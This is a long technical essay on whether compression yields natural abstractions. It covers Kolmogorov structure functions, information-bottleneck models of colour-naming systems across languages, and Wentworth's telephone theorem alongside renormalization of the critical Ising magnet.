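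At lower β the agreement is looser. The same coin could easily give 700 heads in one run and 705 in another, so only about 4.4 of the count's 10 bits are information about the coin's bias. Further tosses, however many, can't share more information than that with the record. The bottleneck therefore starts to blur neighboring counts as β falls, whereas the two-part code always includes the full count.

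If Y is instead the tenth of the 1,000 recorded tosses, the bottleneck keeps that single bit as soon as β exceeds 1, and discards the count. The model part of the two-part code keeps the count and discards the individual tosses, so someone who knows only that there were 700 heads is still missing 0.88 bits about the tenth toss. The full two-part code determines the toss, but only through the index, which counts as noise in this theory. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the algorithmic sufficient statistic as a summary of "all conceivably relevant information" in the data. That is true only if "relevant" means relevant to choosing a model for the string.

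The gap between compressing with and without a relevance variable is widest for a record with no structure. Suppose a hospital tosses a fair coin for each of 1,000 patients to assign a drug or a placebo, and the drug raises the chance of recovery from 10 to 90 percent. The list of assignments is random by design, so its minimal sufficient statistic contains little more than the list's length. But if the relevance variable Y is the tenth patient's recovery, the tenth entry carries 0.531 bits about it. If Y is the recovery of all 1,000 patients, every entry matters, and the bottleneck at large β keeps the complete list.

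Researchers who work on task-independent measures accept this limitation. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define a data source's epiplexity, or structure, as the length of the program that gives the shortest two-part description within a fixed time limit. Uniformly random bits have almost none, however many there are. The paper states that the measure does not take into account whether the structure is relevant to any particular later task.

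### The choices that remain

Even if the structure part cannot serve every purpose, it could still be a natural abstraction, provided that it depends only on the data. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) makes a claim of this kind about sophistication, which is essentially the complexity of the simplest adequate model. Some measures of complexity require the user to choose a smoothing function that blurs out the noise, but the definition of sophistication determines one. Several other choices remain, however, and they affect even the coin record.

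K(x) depends on the programming language. Two languages can disagree by at most the length of a program that translates between them, however long x is, so the choice matters little for very long strings. It matters here because the model part is only 10 bits long, while a translator between two ordinary programming languages takes thousands. Even small differences in notation matter, since a language with a short expression for "seven tenths" can state the count in fewer than 10 bits. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* makes a similar point about coins, that the minimal sufficient statistic is much simpler when the bias is a simple number such as 1/2.

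Because everything here holds only up to a constant, we have to choose how much longer a two-part description may be than the shortest description. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) reports that, for some strings, raising this allowance by an amount proportional to the logarithm of the string's length reduces the structure from almost the whole string to almost nothing.

The coin record is a mild example of this. One can state the coin's bias to the nearest thirty-second instead of stating the count. This takes 5 bits, and encoding the tosses using that bias takes about 882 more. The total is about 887 bits, within a bit of the original code's length, but the part that describes the structure is half as long.

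No program can compute K(x) or the minimal sufficient statistic for every x. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe the best available substitute, which is to run all programs in parallel and keep the set that gives the shortest two-part description so far. The current best changes only finitely many times, but there is no way to tell when it has changed for the last time. Two minds that run the same search for different lengths of time can therefore end up with different models.

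Getting an answer in practice requires restricting the models under consideration, and this choice moves the line between structure and noise more than any other choice does. For example, a record of 1,000 tosses that alternates perfectly between heads and tails takes 1,005 bits to describe if the only models allowed are counts, and the alternation ends up in the index as noise. Gács and colleagues use this string to show that a model class can lack any algorithmic sufficient statistic for some data. If the class also includes repeating patterns, a very short program produces the whole record and almost nothing is left over as noise.

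Even specialists can overlook this regularity. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* considered a string with all its 1s before its 0s, and held that the set of strings with the same number of 1s was still a sufficient statistic for it. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) corrects this. For 700 heads followed by 300 tails, encoding the number of heads and the string's index among strings with that number takes 886 bits, while a program that prints the two runs needs only a small fraction of that.

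With a restricted class, the answer also depends on the notation for the data. Suppose an observer of the original coin records the first toss and then only whether each later toss matches the one before. This notation loses no information, but about 42 percent of the tosses will differ from their predecessor, so a code based on counts now needs about 986 bits, and most of the saving disappears. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that such recoding changes the unrestricted structure function very little, as long as a simple program can translate every string into the new notation and back. The bottleneck doesn't change either, since relabeling the values of X doesn't change their forecasts.

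Allowing every possible model doesn't solve the problem, though. Gács and colleagues proved that if a program may specify a set without giving its exact size, the set of all strings of complexity at most k is a minimal sufficient statistic for every string of complexity k. For the coin record, this set also contains a long run of fair tosses followed by 130 tails, which has nothing to do with a biased coin. The model part would then contain only the record's complexity. They concluded that the unrestricted use of the idea "doesn't seem to uncover most relevant aspects of reality". Requiring programs to give the exact size rules this set out, but that requirement is also a choice.

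Vereshchagin and Shen discuss a more principled repair, which admits a model only if a short program that halts on every input can compute the model from the data. Such a model is, roughly, one of the groups in a simple way of sorting all strings. Sorting by number of heads is simple in this sense, so the condition still allows the head count as a summary. Researchers have proved that for some strings it excludes the artificial models. The condition brings the theory closer to the bottleneck, whose summaries at large β are also groupings. But it was added because the models it excludes look unnatural, so it can't be independent evidence about which models are natural.

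*Two problems for sophistication* (2015) argues that many proposed measures of structure are unsound and that an objective measure may be impossible. Gács and colleagues are less pessimistic, but say that in practice one must first use background knowledge to fix the model class, "establishing what meaning the data can have". They give the example of a painting, where the relevant information may be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on the viewer's interest. In the information bottleneck, the relevance variable Y would represent that interest.

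Finzi and colleagues' time limit introduces a different kind of dependence, on the observer's computing power. Suppose a cryptographic random number generator produced 1,000 bits from a secret 128-bit seed. An observer with unlimited time could describe them with a short program for the generator and 128 bits to specify the seed. An observer with realistic time limits cannot distinguish the output from fair coin tosses, and has to treat all 1,000 bits as noise. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this for generators that meet the standard definition of security.

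Limits on computation can also create structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules update a grid of cells, and patterns emerge that move and collide in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computation could ignore these patterns and run the rules, but Finzi and colleagues argue that a limited observer does better by learning the kinds of objects and how they behave. Such objects would be good candidates for natural abstractions among minds with similar limits, even if those minds shared no task.

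## Color names: a relevance variable taken from human perception

The senses can supply a relevance variable, so that nobody has to invent one. If human vision supplies a Y that everyone shares, the bottleneck should produce categories that people already use, and color words are a good place to check. Languages differ widely in how they divide up colors, yet unrelated languages often divide them in similar ways. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp, Regier and Tishby, 2018) is the best-known test. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the same model and its results.

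### What plays X and what plays Y

The data come mostly from the World Color Survey, whose fieldworkers asked native speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialized societies to name each of 330 color chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added American English. They defined each language's encoder as the share of its speakers who used a given word for a given chip.

Their model is a game in which a speaker has a color in mind and a listener has to work out which one from a single word.

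- X is the speaker's meaning, which is a probability distribution over colors instead of a single color. Each chip has its own meaning, a bell curve centered on that chip in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance roughly matches how different two colors look to people. The width of the curve is the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart.
- Y is the particular color the speaker is thinking of, which the model draws from that bell curve.
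- T is the word.
- The probability of each meaning, p(x), is the need distribution. It represents how often speakers have to communicate each color.

The listener averages the meanings the word could express, which gives the forecast p(y|t) from the encoder formula. A lexicon is accurate if the listener's forecast is close to the speaker's meaning, and complex if its words carry a lot of information about that meaning.

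No two chips have the same meaning, so in the limit of large β every chip gets its own word and there are no color categories. The model produces categories only at finite β, and the need distribution helps shape them, though it has no effect in the limit.

The other influence is the distance between meanings. For two bell curves of equal width σ whose centers are a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ² ln 2) bits, which is 0.72 bits for colors one width apart and 11.5 bits for colors four widths apart. These values are only approximate for the survey, because its chips fill just part of the space. Squared distance in a model of human vision therefore enters through Y, even though the bottleneck was meant to spare its user from choosing a distortion function.

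### How close languages come to the limit

For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues picked the β at which the language's score on the bottleneck objective came closest to the best possible score. They defined inefficiency as the remaining gap divided by β. The average inefficiency was 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.07. An earlier principle from Regier, Kemp and Kay, which measures complexity by the number of common color words, gave an average inefficiency of 0.70 in the same setting.

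The languages' color categories also resembled those of their best-fitting artificial systems. The average dissimilarity was 0.18, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 for the earlier principle. Little of this advantage appears to come from the freedom to fit β. When Zaslavsky and colleagues instead compared each language with the optimal system of equal complexity, as the earlier principle does, the dissimilarity rose only to 0.21.

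A single number, β, accounts for much of the variation between languages, and small changes in it produce qualitatively different vocabularies. At any β up to 1, one word for all colors is optimal. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, which re-implemented the model and replicated the result, places natural languages near the simple end of the trade-off. The survey's languages have complexities between 0.84 and 2.65 bits. About six equally common words with sharp boundaries would reach the top of that range, whereas a separate word for each of the 330 chips would have a complexity of 8.4 bits if speakers needed them all equally often.

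As β rises from 1, the optimal system goes through a series of abrupt transitions at which new categories appear. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 that languages gain color words in a roughly fixed order, starting with dark and light, then red, and later colors such as green, yellow and blue. *Information-Theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) reports that the bottleneck's sequence captures key ideas of that theory. Unlike the theory, the bottleneck also accounts for the soft edges of categories in real languages and the large regions of color space that have no agreed name.

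The agreement is weakest for languages with three color words, where the optimal systems deviate somewhat from the observed ones. Some color researchers also dispute Berlin and Kay's sequence, partly because the survey's chips confound hue with saturation, so matching the sequence is not decisive evidence.

### What the perceptual space supplies

A near-optimal score is easy to get. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies with three to ten words each. They picked a random chip as the center of each category and assigned the other chips to words by their distance from the centers in CIELAB space. These vocabularies tended to be more efficient than human languages of similar complexity. The 38 percent that were clearly unlike every language in the survey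 were also more efficient than the human languages.

So most of the efficiency seems to come from the perceptual space. Any vocabulary that divides the space into compact regions scores well, wherever those regions lie. This fits with how the bottleneck's iterative procedure can reach different solutions depending on its starting guess. The resemblance between human systems and the best-fitting optimal ones is stronger evidence than the efficiency score, because it depends on where the boundaries fall.

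Something else must then select human-like systems from the efficient ones, and Carlsson and colleagues tried cultural transmission. In their simulations, a neural network learned color words from samples that the previous generation produced, played a communication game with a partner, and passed samples on to the next generation. The resulting systems were efficient and resembled human languages more than the random ones did. Even when the networks had 100 words available, they ended up within the human range of complexity. But the simulations included human perception and human needs, because Carlsson and colleagues gave the networks colors as CIELAB coordinates, rewarded them according to CIELAB distance, and drew the colors from the need distribution that Zaslavsky and colleagues had inferred from human languages.

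In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a color-discrimination game and found that they traded accuracy against complexity much as human languages do. They concluded that efficient color categories are a general property of communication with discrete symbols and do not depend on specifically human biology. They may be right about efficiency, but they also acknowledged that the networks' categories differed somewhat from typical human ones, so the result doesn't show that discrete communication leads to the same categories humans use.

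A more direct test is to keep compressing color but replace Y with a variable other than perceived color. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* does this with photographs of everyday objects. X is the average color of an object and Y is the object's class, such as apple or banana, so the best color words are the ones that help most in identifying objects. The method, which uses the entropy-penalizing variant of the bottleneck, recovered some recognizable color classes, but they only partly matched the categories in human languages.

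The result is hard to interpret. The mismatch might reflect poor data, because average color is a crude description of an object. The partial match depends partly on human vision, because people chose the object classes and cameras record color in three channels designed for human eyes. Still, the agreement was much weaker with this Y than in the original study.

### What the need distribution supplies

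A small example shows why need matters even when perception is fixed. Suppose a language has only two words for three colors in a row, red, orange and yellow, and the speaker's meaning is slightly blurred. When the speaker means red, the meaning assigns 80 percent probability to red and 20 percent to orange. For yellow, it assigns 80 percent to yellow and 20 percent to orange, and for orange, it assigns 80 percent to orange and 10 percent to each neighbor.

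If 60 percent of conversations are about red and 20 percent each are about orange and yellow, the most accurate two-word vocabulary has one word for red and another for both orange and yellow. It loses 0.17 of the 0.71 bits that the meanings carry about Y, while grouping red with orange would lose 0.25 bits. If people mention yellow most instead, the most accurate vocabulary groups orange with red, even though the colors look the same as before.

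Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred how often people talk about each color from the naming data, rather than measuring it directly. For each language, they found the distribution of colors under which its words would convey the most information, then averaged these distributions over all the languages. This method assigns high frequencies to colors that languages already name precisely, so the argument risks being partly circular.

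To keep a language from determining its own need distribution, they held out a fifth of the languages at a time and estimated need from the rest. But the held-out languages are human languages too, so any habit that all human languages share would still have affected the estimate.

*Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) provides a better check, using a separate estimate of need. Edward Gibson and colleagues had estimated need from photographs by counting how often each color appeared in a foreground object and not in the background. The 2018 study compared this distribution with the naming data for 80 of the chips. If a vocabulary is well adapted to need, the information a listener still lacks after hearing a color's name should rise with the negative logarithm of how often speakers need that color. The two were strongly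 correlated (r = 0.83) for the photograph-based distribution, but much less so (r = 0.32) for one inferred from artificial vocabularies that cluster the chips by distance in CIELAB space.

Need therefore affects color words in a way that perception alone does not explain, and the photographs provide evidence of need that is independent of the words. However, the test measures how precisely languages name each color and does not recompute the optimal categories using the distribution from the photographs.

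The same study found that the reported tendency of languages to communicate warm colors more precisely than cool ones depends on the assumed need. The tendency appears when need is equal for all colors or estimated from photographs, but disappears when need is inferred from the languages themselves.

Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) changed the components of the model one at a time in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*. They studied convexity, the property that a category containing two colors also contains the colors between them, which many linguists regard as typical of word meanings. In a toy world of eleven items in a line, the correlation between efficiency and convexity was 0.93 when all items had equal need, and 0.29 when the two end items had 91 percent of the need. Replacing each single-peaked meaning with a two-peaked one had almost no effect on either correlation.

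They also tried a world in which meanings at opposite ends of the line had identical forecasts of Y. With need concentrated at those ends, the correlation became −0.95. The efficient categories joined the two ends and left out the middle, which follows from the merging rule but is unlike a typical word meaning. For the real color data the correlation was 0.30, close to the value in the toy world with skewed need. Efficient compression therefore doesn't always produce natural-looking categories, and whether it does depends heavily on the need distribution.

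Languages also differ in how often their speakers need to refer to each color. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues inferred these needs for 130 languages and found that some regions of color space were needed thirty times as much as others. The most needed colors tended to be those of salient objects, including the ripe fruits that primates eat. Differences between languages were partly related to geography and the local plants and animals, and giving each language its own need distribution improved predictions of its color vocabulary. So people with the same color vision can have good reasons to divide colors differently.

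### Language change and other domains

If efficiency shapes color words, languages should stay efficient as they change. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* compares records of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, made about four decades apart. The language's color vocabulary had changed but was still close to the theoretical limit of efficiency. Random drift probably would not have produced this result, even if it preserved structured categories. The comparison with drift is useful because Carlsson and colleagues' random systems suggest that any reasonable vocabulary might be close to the limit.

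*Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* (2023) describes languages as converging on a small set of efficient color-naming systems, with each language's existing vocabulary limiting which system it adopts next. This resembles Lang and colleagues' picture of minds that draw on a common stock of abstractions, except that the stock of color-naming systems depends on a shared perceptual space.

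Researchers have since applied the model beyond color. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) covers names for household containers in Dutch and French, and categories of animals. The efficient systems for animals along the theoretical limit form a sequence that reproduces parts of a hierarchy found by comparing languages. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists further applications to grammatical person, to words such as "this" and "that", and to tense.

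In each case the speaker compresses meanings into words that preserve information about some universe of things to talk about, and researchers have to specify both that universe and the meanings over it. Zaslavsky and colleagues point out that the meaning space is the only part of their model specific to color. This makes the method general, but every new domain needs a new relevance variable Y. Color scientists had spent decades mapping which colors look alike, and nothing as well tested exists for tense. Success in many domains is good evidence that languages compress efficiently relative to plausible relevance variables, but weaker evidence that the bottleneck could have found the categories without being given those variables.

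### Language models as a test of other minds

Language models may offer a way to test color naming in systems without eyes. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky adapted the cultural-transmission experiment by giving models randomly generated color vocabularies and using each model's output as the next round's examples. Over the rounds, the models made the vocabularies more efficient, as human participants do. But only Google's Gemini 2.0, the strongest at learning from examples in a prompt, reproduced the wide range of trade-offs seen among people, while the other models settled on very simple systems. When asked to name colors in English, the models varied widely, and larger ones trained to follow instructions were more efficient and closer to English speakers.

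The random starting vocabularies make it unlikely that the models were simply reciting English color terms. The models still depend on human perception, because they learned from text written by sighted people, which contains much information about which colors look alike. The experiment therefore supports the idea that learners with a roughly human Y drift toward efficient categories, but it provides little evidence about learners with a different Y.

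Outside color, too, efficient categories can differ from human ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports that the clusters in language models' representations are closer to optimal compressions than human categories are. This could mean that people compress badly, or that human categories serve purposes the score leaves out, in which case the researchers measured people against the wrong relevance variable. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

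### Eyes of a different kind

The color studies give a good explanation of why people who have never met use similar categories. Their visual systems give them nearly the same relevance variable Y, their needs overlap, and their languages differ mainly in how complex their color naming systems are. The researchers had to model Y, but nobody had to choose it for the speakers. The objection that two users can choose unrelated relevance variables is therefore much weaker for humans, at least for color.

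Minds with different senses could all compress optimally and still disagree about which surfaces have the same color. For somebody who cannot distinguish red from green, two chips that differ only along that dimension have the same meaning, so the bottleneck would not give them different words at any value of β. A bee can see ultraviolet patterns on petals that look uniform to us, so it would need categories for differences that the 330 chips don't represent.

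We might expect more agreement than this if color perception itself adapted to the statistics of natural scenes, as the psychologist Roger Shepard argued. Part of Y would then come from sunlight and the surfaces it falls on, and creatures that evolved under the same light might have partly similar color spaces. Zaslavsky and colleagues, in their study of communicative need, accept this possibility but distinguish how often a color appears in the world from how often people need to communicate it. They think perception probably adapted to the first and language to the second. For example, leaves and sky are almost everywhere, but people may have much more reason to mention a ripe fruit.

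## A magnet at its critical point: the distant surroundings as relevance variable

Human vision supplied the relevance variable for color words, so creatures with different eyes could have a different one. A relevance variable that comes from the system itself would not depend on the observer. One candidate is everything far away from X, because minds deal with most objects from a distance, and only a small part of what happens inside an object has any effect at that distance.

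### Abstraction as information at a distance

Wentworth considered a definition of abstraction that has the same weakness as the bottleneck. It takes a detailed model of a system and a set of questions about it, and keeps exactly the information that bears on the questions. In *Public Static*, he objects that anything can then count as a map of anything else, because one can always pick questions that the map happens to answer.

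His solution, set out in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), is to ask only about distant things. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer doesn't need to know the exact voltages in the processor, because a few microns away only the numbers they encode matter. Similarly, an astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points.

To make this precise, Wentworth describes the world by a list of variables and decides, for each variable X, which others count as nearby. A summary f(X) is adequate if

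P(far | f(X)) = P(far | X),

where "far" stands for all the variables that are not nearby. This makes f(X) a sufficient statistic of X for the distant variables. Wentworth adds that one can go on to look for the adequate summary with the least information, which is the minimal sufficient statistic. It is also what the bottleneck produces at large β when Y is everything far away.

Wentworth expects such summaries to be small because X affects distant things only through many noisy variables in between, which wipe out most of the detail. He proves that variables that are all far from one another are independent once their summaries are known. He leaves what counts as nearby to the application, which might use distance in space, distance in time or position in a network of causes.

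### The telephone theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth asked what kind of information can survive being passed through many steps. He compared the world to the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, … the versions that successive players whisper, each depending only on the one before. The layers of air around a hot toaster form such a chain, and so do snapshots of a box of gas at successive moments. The only requirement is that each step influences later ones entirely through the steps in between.

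The argument has three steps:

1. The information I(M₀;Mₙ) can't increase with n, because a player who hears only the previous whisper can't learn more about the original than that whisper contained.
2. It can't fall below zero, so it must level off at some limit.
3. Once it is close to the limit, each further step loses almost nothing.

So in the long run, the chain either passes information on almost perfectly or loses it entirely. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives an exact version for a single step. Two neighboring layers carry the same amount of information about M₀ exactly when some quantity that can be computed from either layer, always with the same result, contains everything that either layer reveals about M₀. The forecast P(M₀|Mₙ), which is again the minimal sufficient statistic, is then such a quantity.

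Suppose the message is the results of two fair coin tosses, and each player repeats the first toss perfectly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. The first player's whisper carries 0.53 bits about the second toss, the fifth player's 0.08 bits and the tenth player's 0.008. Every player's whisper carries the full bit about the first toss. For a sealed box of gas, Wentworth's examples of perfectly conserved quantities are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which physicists also use to describe a gas.

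The theorem is weaker than this example suggests. It doesn't imply that the surviving summary is small, since it also holds for a chain that passes on everything. Wentworth had cited it as support for small summaries, but in *Brief responses to the critiques* he agreed that his claim was too strong.

The surviving quantity also need not match exactly between any two layers. In Wentworth's example, somebody cuts two new pieces of string to the length of an old one, with a random error in each cut, throws the old one away, and repeats the process with each new piece. No piece exactly matches its parent, and the average length changes with each generation. But the number of pieces doubles each time, so more of the new errors cancel out. If each cut has a typical error of 1 millimeter, the average differs from the original length by about 0.71 millimeters after one round and 0.87 after two, and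 the typical error never exceeds 1 millimeter. Information about the original length therefore survives indefinitely, although the probability of an exact match is zero at every step. In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Lang, Chan and Jenner warn that readers who know the theorem only from summaries are likely to miss this.

A commenter on Wentworth's post called the mathematics "pretty tautological". On this reading, it shows only that the forecast contains everything needed for forecasting, and that a chain can't keep losing information forever. The commenter also pointed out that the theorem concerns predictions about one fixed M₀ from more and more distant layers. An abstraction of a nearby object should support predictions about many different distant things, which the theorem doesn't cover.

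The theorem also gives little information about finite distances. In the coin example, the first few players still know something useful about the second toss. If every part of the message eventually fades, the theorem implies only that nothing is left in the limit, and doesn't distinguish parts that fade slowly from parts that fade at once.

### A magnet and its large-scale features

Physicists make this distinction using the renormalization group, and a standard test case for it is the two-dimensional Ising model, a square grid of atoms that each point up or down. Neighbors tend to point the same way, and heat disrupts the agreement. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K × (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs)), where K is larger when the magnet is colder. A hot magnet has only small patches of agreement, with about as many atoms pointing up as down, while in a cold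 one most atoms point the same way. At the critical temperature in between, where K is about 0.44, there are patches of every size.

Physicists apply the renormalization group by repeatedly replacing small groups of atoms with summaries, zooming out, and checking how the description changes. They characterize each local quantity, called an operator, by its scaling dimension Δ. At the critical point, the correlation between an operator's values at two places a distance r apart falls as r to the power −2Δ, so an operator with a low Δ stays correlated over long distances. In the Ising model, the magnetization (the surplus of ups over downs) has the lowest Δ, 1/8, followed by the energy, which depends on how many neighbors agree, with a Δ of 1. When the distance between two points grows from one atom to a hundred, the correlation of their magnetizations falls to about a third of its original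 value, while the correlation of their energies falls to a ten-thousandth.

Physicists call an operator relevant if the effect of a small push in its favor grows as one zooms out. In two dimensions this happens when Δ is below 2, and the operators with the lowest Δ are the most relevant. Both the magnetization and the energy qualify, so an experimenter has to set both the magnetic field and the temperature to reach the critical point. This notion of relevance assumes a preference for large scales, but no user or task.

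### The bottleneck finds the magnetization

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, connected this notion of relevance to the bottleneck's. They let X be the state of a block of atoms, V, and Y be the environment, E, the rest of the system beyond a buffer zone around the block. The buffer excludes the block's immediate neighbors, whose correlations with it are mostly short-range detail. Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel had postulated this choice of Y in 2018 for the real-space mutual information method, which fixes the number of values the summary can take instead of fixing β. Numerical results had been encouraging, but the connection to the theory of renormalization was unclear.

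For the proof, Gordon and colleagues wrap the magnet around a cylinder with L atoms in each ring. V is one section of the cylinder, the buffer is the next L_B rings, and E is a section beyond the buffer. Atoms interact only over short distances, so each ring affects distant rings only through the rings in between.

A table called the transfer matrix describes how the state of one ring affects the next. Its eigenvectors are patterns of influence that keep their shape from ring to ring and shrink by a constant factor. Each pattern corresponds to an operator, and for large L the factor is exp(−2πΔ/L) per ring. Influence that crosses the whole buffer through an operator therefore shrinks to exp(−2πΔL_B/L) of its original strength. If the buffer is wide enough, only the operator with the lowest Δ still matters, and

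P(e|v) = P(e) (1 + ε r_v r_e).

Here ε is the strength of that operator after it has crossed the buffer. The number r_v depends only on the ring of V that borders the buffer, and r_e only on the ring of E that borders it. In the Ising model, r_v measures the magnetization of V's ring.

Two states of the block with the same r_v lead to the same forecast for E, so by the merging rule the bottleneck can't separate them at any β for which the formula is accurate. The optimal encoder therefore depends on the block only through its most relevant operator.

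They also predicted when the summary starts to keep any information. As β increases, the summary stays empty until

β = 1/ε² ≈ exp(4πΔL_B/L),

with the lowest Δ in the exponent. The toy recordings followed the same rule. The typist's transcript has a correlation of 0.8 with the word, and one over the square of 0.8 is 1.56, the β at which the word entered the summary.

These are the values for a critical Ising magnet when L is large:

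| Buffer width, in circumferences | Strength left, magnetization | Strength left, energy | β at which the magnetization enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.002 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.000003 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.000000007 | 111 |

The strength of both operators falls to zero as the buffer gets longer, so the telephone theorem implies that no information survives on this cylinder. The bottleneck is more useful here because it compares how quickly different features fade, but β has to grow exponentially with the buffer's length for the bottleneck to keep any information.

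To test the theory, Gordon and colleagues gave an ordinary bottleneck solver samples from a critical Ising magnet on a cylinder only three atoms around, and limited the summary to two values. The solver had no information about operators or scaling dimensions. Its encoder was completely random up to the predicted β. Above that value, the encoder depended on the magnetization of the edge ring, in excellent agreement with the formula.

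A ring of three atoms is small enough to work out directly. Its transfer matrix shrinks the magnetization pattern by a factor of 0.758 per ring, close to the 0.770 from the large-L formula. The value of r_v is 1.09 if all three atoms of the edge ring point up and 0.45 if two do, and the signs flip if most point down. At 1.5 times the threshold β and with a wide buffer, the best encoder gives the label "up" to 93 percent of blocks whose edge ring is all up, and to 75 percent of those with two ups and one down.

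The summaries also reflect the system's symmetries. Turning every atom upside down leaves the probabilities in the Ising model unchanged, and it swaps the two labels in the optimal summary. Gordon and colleagues prove a general version of this for β up to the point where a second feature enters, provided that the summary can take enough values. They suggest using this result to discover symmetries that are not obvious from a system's microscopic description. When the summary has too few values, the bottleneck can break a symmetry, as they show with an example that has a fourfold symmetry and a two-valued summary. So limiting the summary's size, as real-space mutual information does, can affect which features the summary keeps.

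### How far the proof goes

The proof assumes a buffer much longer than the cylinder's circumference, interactions of finite range, and a single most relevant operator. The explicit solution for the encoder also assumes strong compression, with β close to the value at which the encoder first retains a feature. At a fixed buffer width, the encoder retains more features if β is large enough.

Wentworth's exact definition, which corresponds to the limit of large β, does not compress the block enough to give the magnetization. In the Ising model, every arrangement of the edge ring leads to a slightly different forecast for E, however wide the buffer is. The minimal sufficient statistic for the distant environment is therefore the complete state of the edge ring, which discards only the block's interior. Getting the magnetization requires losing a little information, either by choosing a finite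 β or by limiting the size of the summary.

*Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026), which treats quantum systems, avoids this choice by requiring a coarse-graining step to preserve all of a region's mutual information with everything outside it. This criterion has no buffer, so it also preserves short-range correlations across the region's boundary. A step meets the criterion exactly when it can be undone by acting on the coarse-grained region alone.

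A three-atom ring is a very small test, but there is evidence from larger systems. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reports that researchers have improved real-space mutual information with machine learning and demonstrated it on various nontrivial physical systems. Gordon and colleagues considered disordered and out-of-equilibrium systems promising but challenging cases for future work.

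### Other choices of the relevance variable

The result for the magnet depends on setting Y to the distant environment. Kline and Palmer (2021) studied other choices of Y, with all the variables jointly Gaussian, in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*.

They found that the bottleneck resembles renormalization even before anyone specifies what Y means. Compressing a signal at one β and then compressing the result at another has the same effect as compressing the signal once at a third β. For example, two rounds at β = 3 are equivalent to one round at β = 1.8. The quantity β/(β − 1) multiplies from round to round, here 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, just as zoom factors multiply when one zooms out twice, although the calculation doesn't involve distance in space.

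Y then determines which features of X the summary keeps. In their example, X is a fluctuating field made of waves of different lengths, and Y is a random source that pushes on the field. If the source is equally strong at all wavelengths, the bottleneck keeps the longest waves first, much as standard renormalization does. With the model's constants set to 1, infinitely long waves enter the summary at β = 2, and shorter waves, with wavenumber 2, enter at β = 6.

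If the source is much stronger at short wavelengths, the order can reverse. For example, if its strength at wavenumber q is (1 + q²)², the infinitely long waves still enter at β = 2, but those with wavenumber 2 enter at β = 1.2, so the bottleneck discards the long waves before the short ones as compression increases. Kline and Palmer caution that this extreme case is hard to interpret for a truly continuous field. For a third kind of source, the bottleneck selects features that are not waves, and their order has no simple physical meaning.

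Long-distance features therefore come first only if the joint distribution of X and Y makes them the most informative. Kline and Palmer credit Gordon and colleagues with showing that X and Y "can be chosen to enforce" the physicists' notion of relevance. They also list other choices of Y, such as the signal that drives a system or the system's future. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) uses the system's future.

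### What someone still has to choose

The magnet is a much better case for naturalness than the recordings or the color words. Given a wide buffer, the bottleneck picks out the same feature that physicists had identified by other means, without using any information about human perception or interests. Two observers who care about different distant parts of the magnet would both benefit from tracking the magnetization, because it carries nearly all the information that reaches either of them. This is a concrete version of Lang, Chan and Jenner's argument that minds have to predict similar things because most details never reach them.

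But someone still chose the block, the width of the buffer and distance itself as the criterion.

The choice of block matters little in a magnet because its parts are statistically alike, so a block anywhere on the cylinder has the same most relevant operator. Real-space mutual information is well suited to uniform systems like this. A kitchen is not uniform, and a block containing half a toaster and some of the air beside it would have a less useful summary than one containing the whole toaster. Lang and colleagues point out a related problem with the telephone theorem, which is that the abstraction it yields depends on which layers one chooses. Wentworth replies that the local structure of physics strongly favors some ways of dividing up the world over others, but Lang and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter.

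The buffer width is also easier to choose for a critical magnet than for most systems. At the critical temperature, the only natural unit of length is the spacing of the atoms, so the magnetization is the most persistent feature at every larger scale. Changing the width of a wide buffer changes how large β has to be, but not which feature the bottleneck keeps first. This holds only when the temperature is exactly critical. In a hotter magnet, correlations die out beyond a certain length, so spins much farther away than that carry almost no information about the block.

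The relevant information about an ordinary object also depends on distance, an objection that Lang and colleagues make with their rotating gear. Someone standing a few feet away can use the gear's speed to predict what it will do to the things around it. An observer in another galaxy can't, because noise has washed out the speed. The speed also stops mattering over time, and by the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy is left, nothing will depend on how fast the gear once turned. Lang and colleagues therefore think that most interesting abstractions belong to finite distances, which theorems about infinite limits don't describe. Wentworth replied that he totally agreed and was already working on finite versions.

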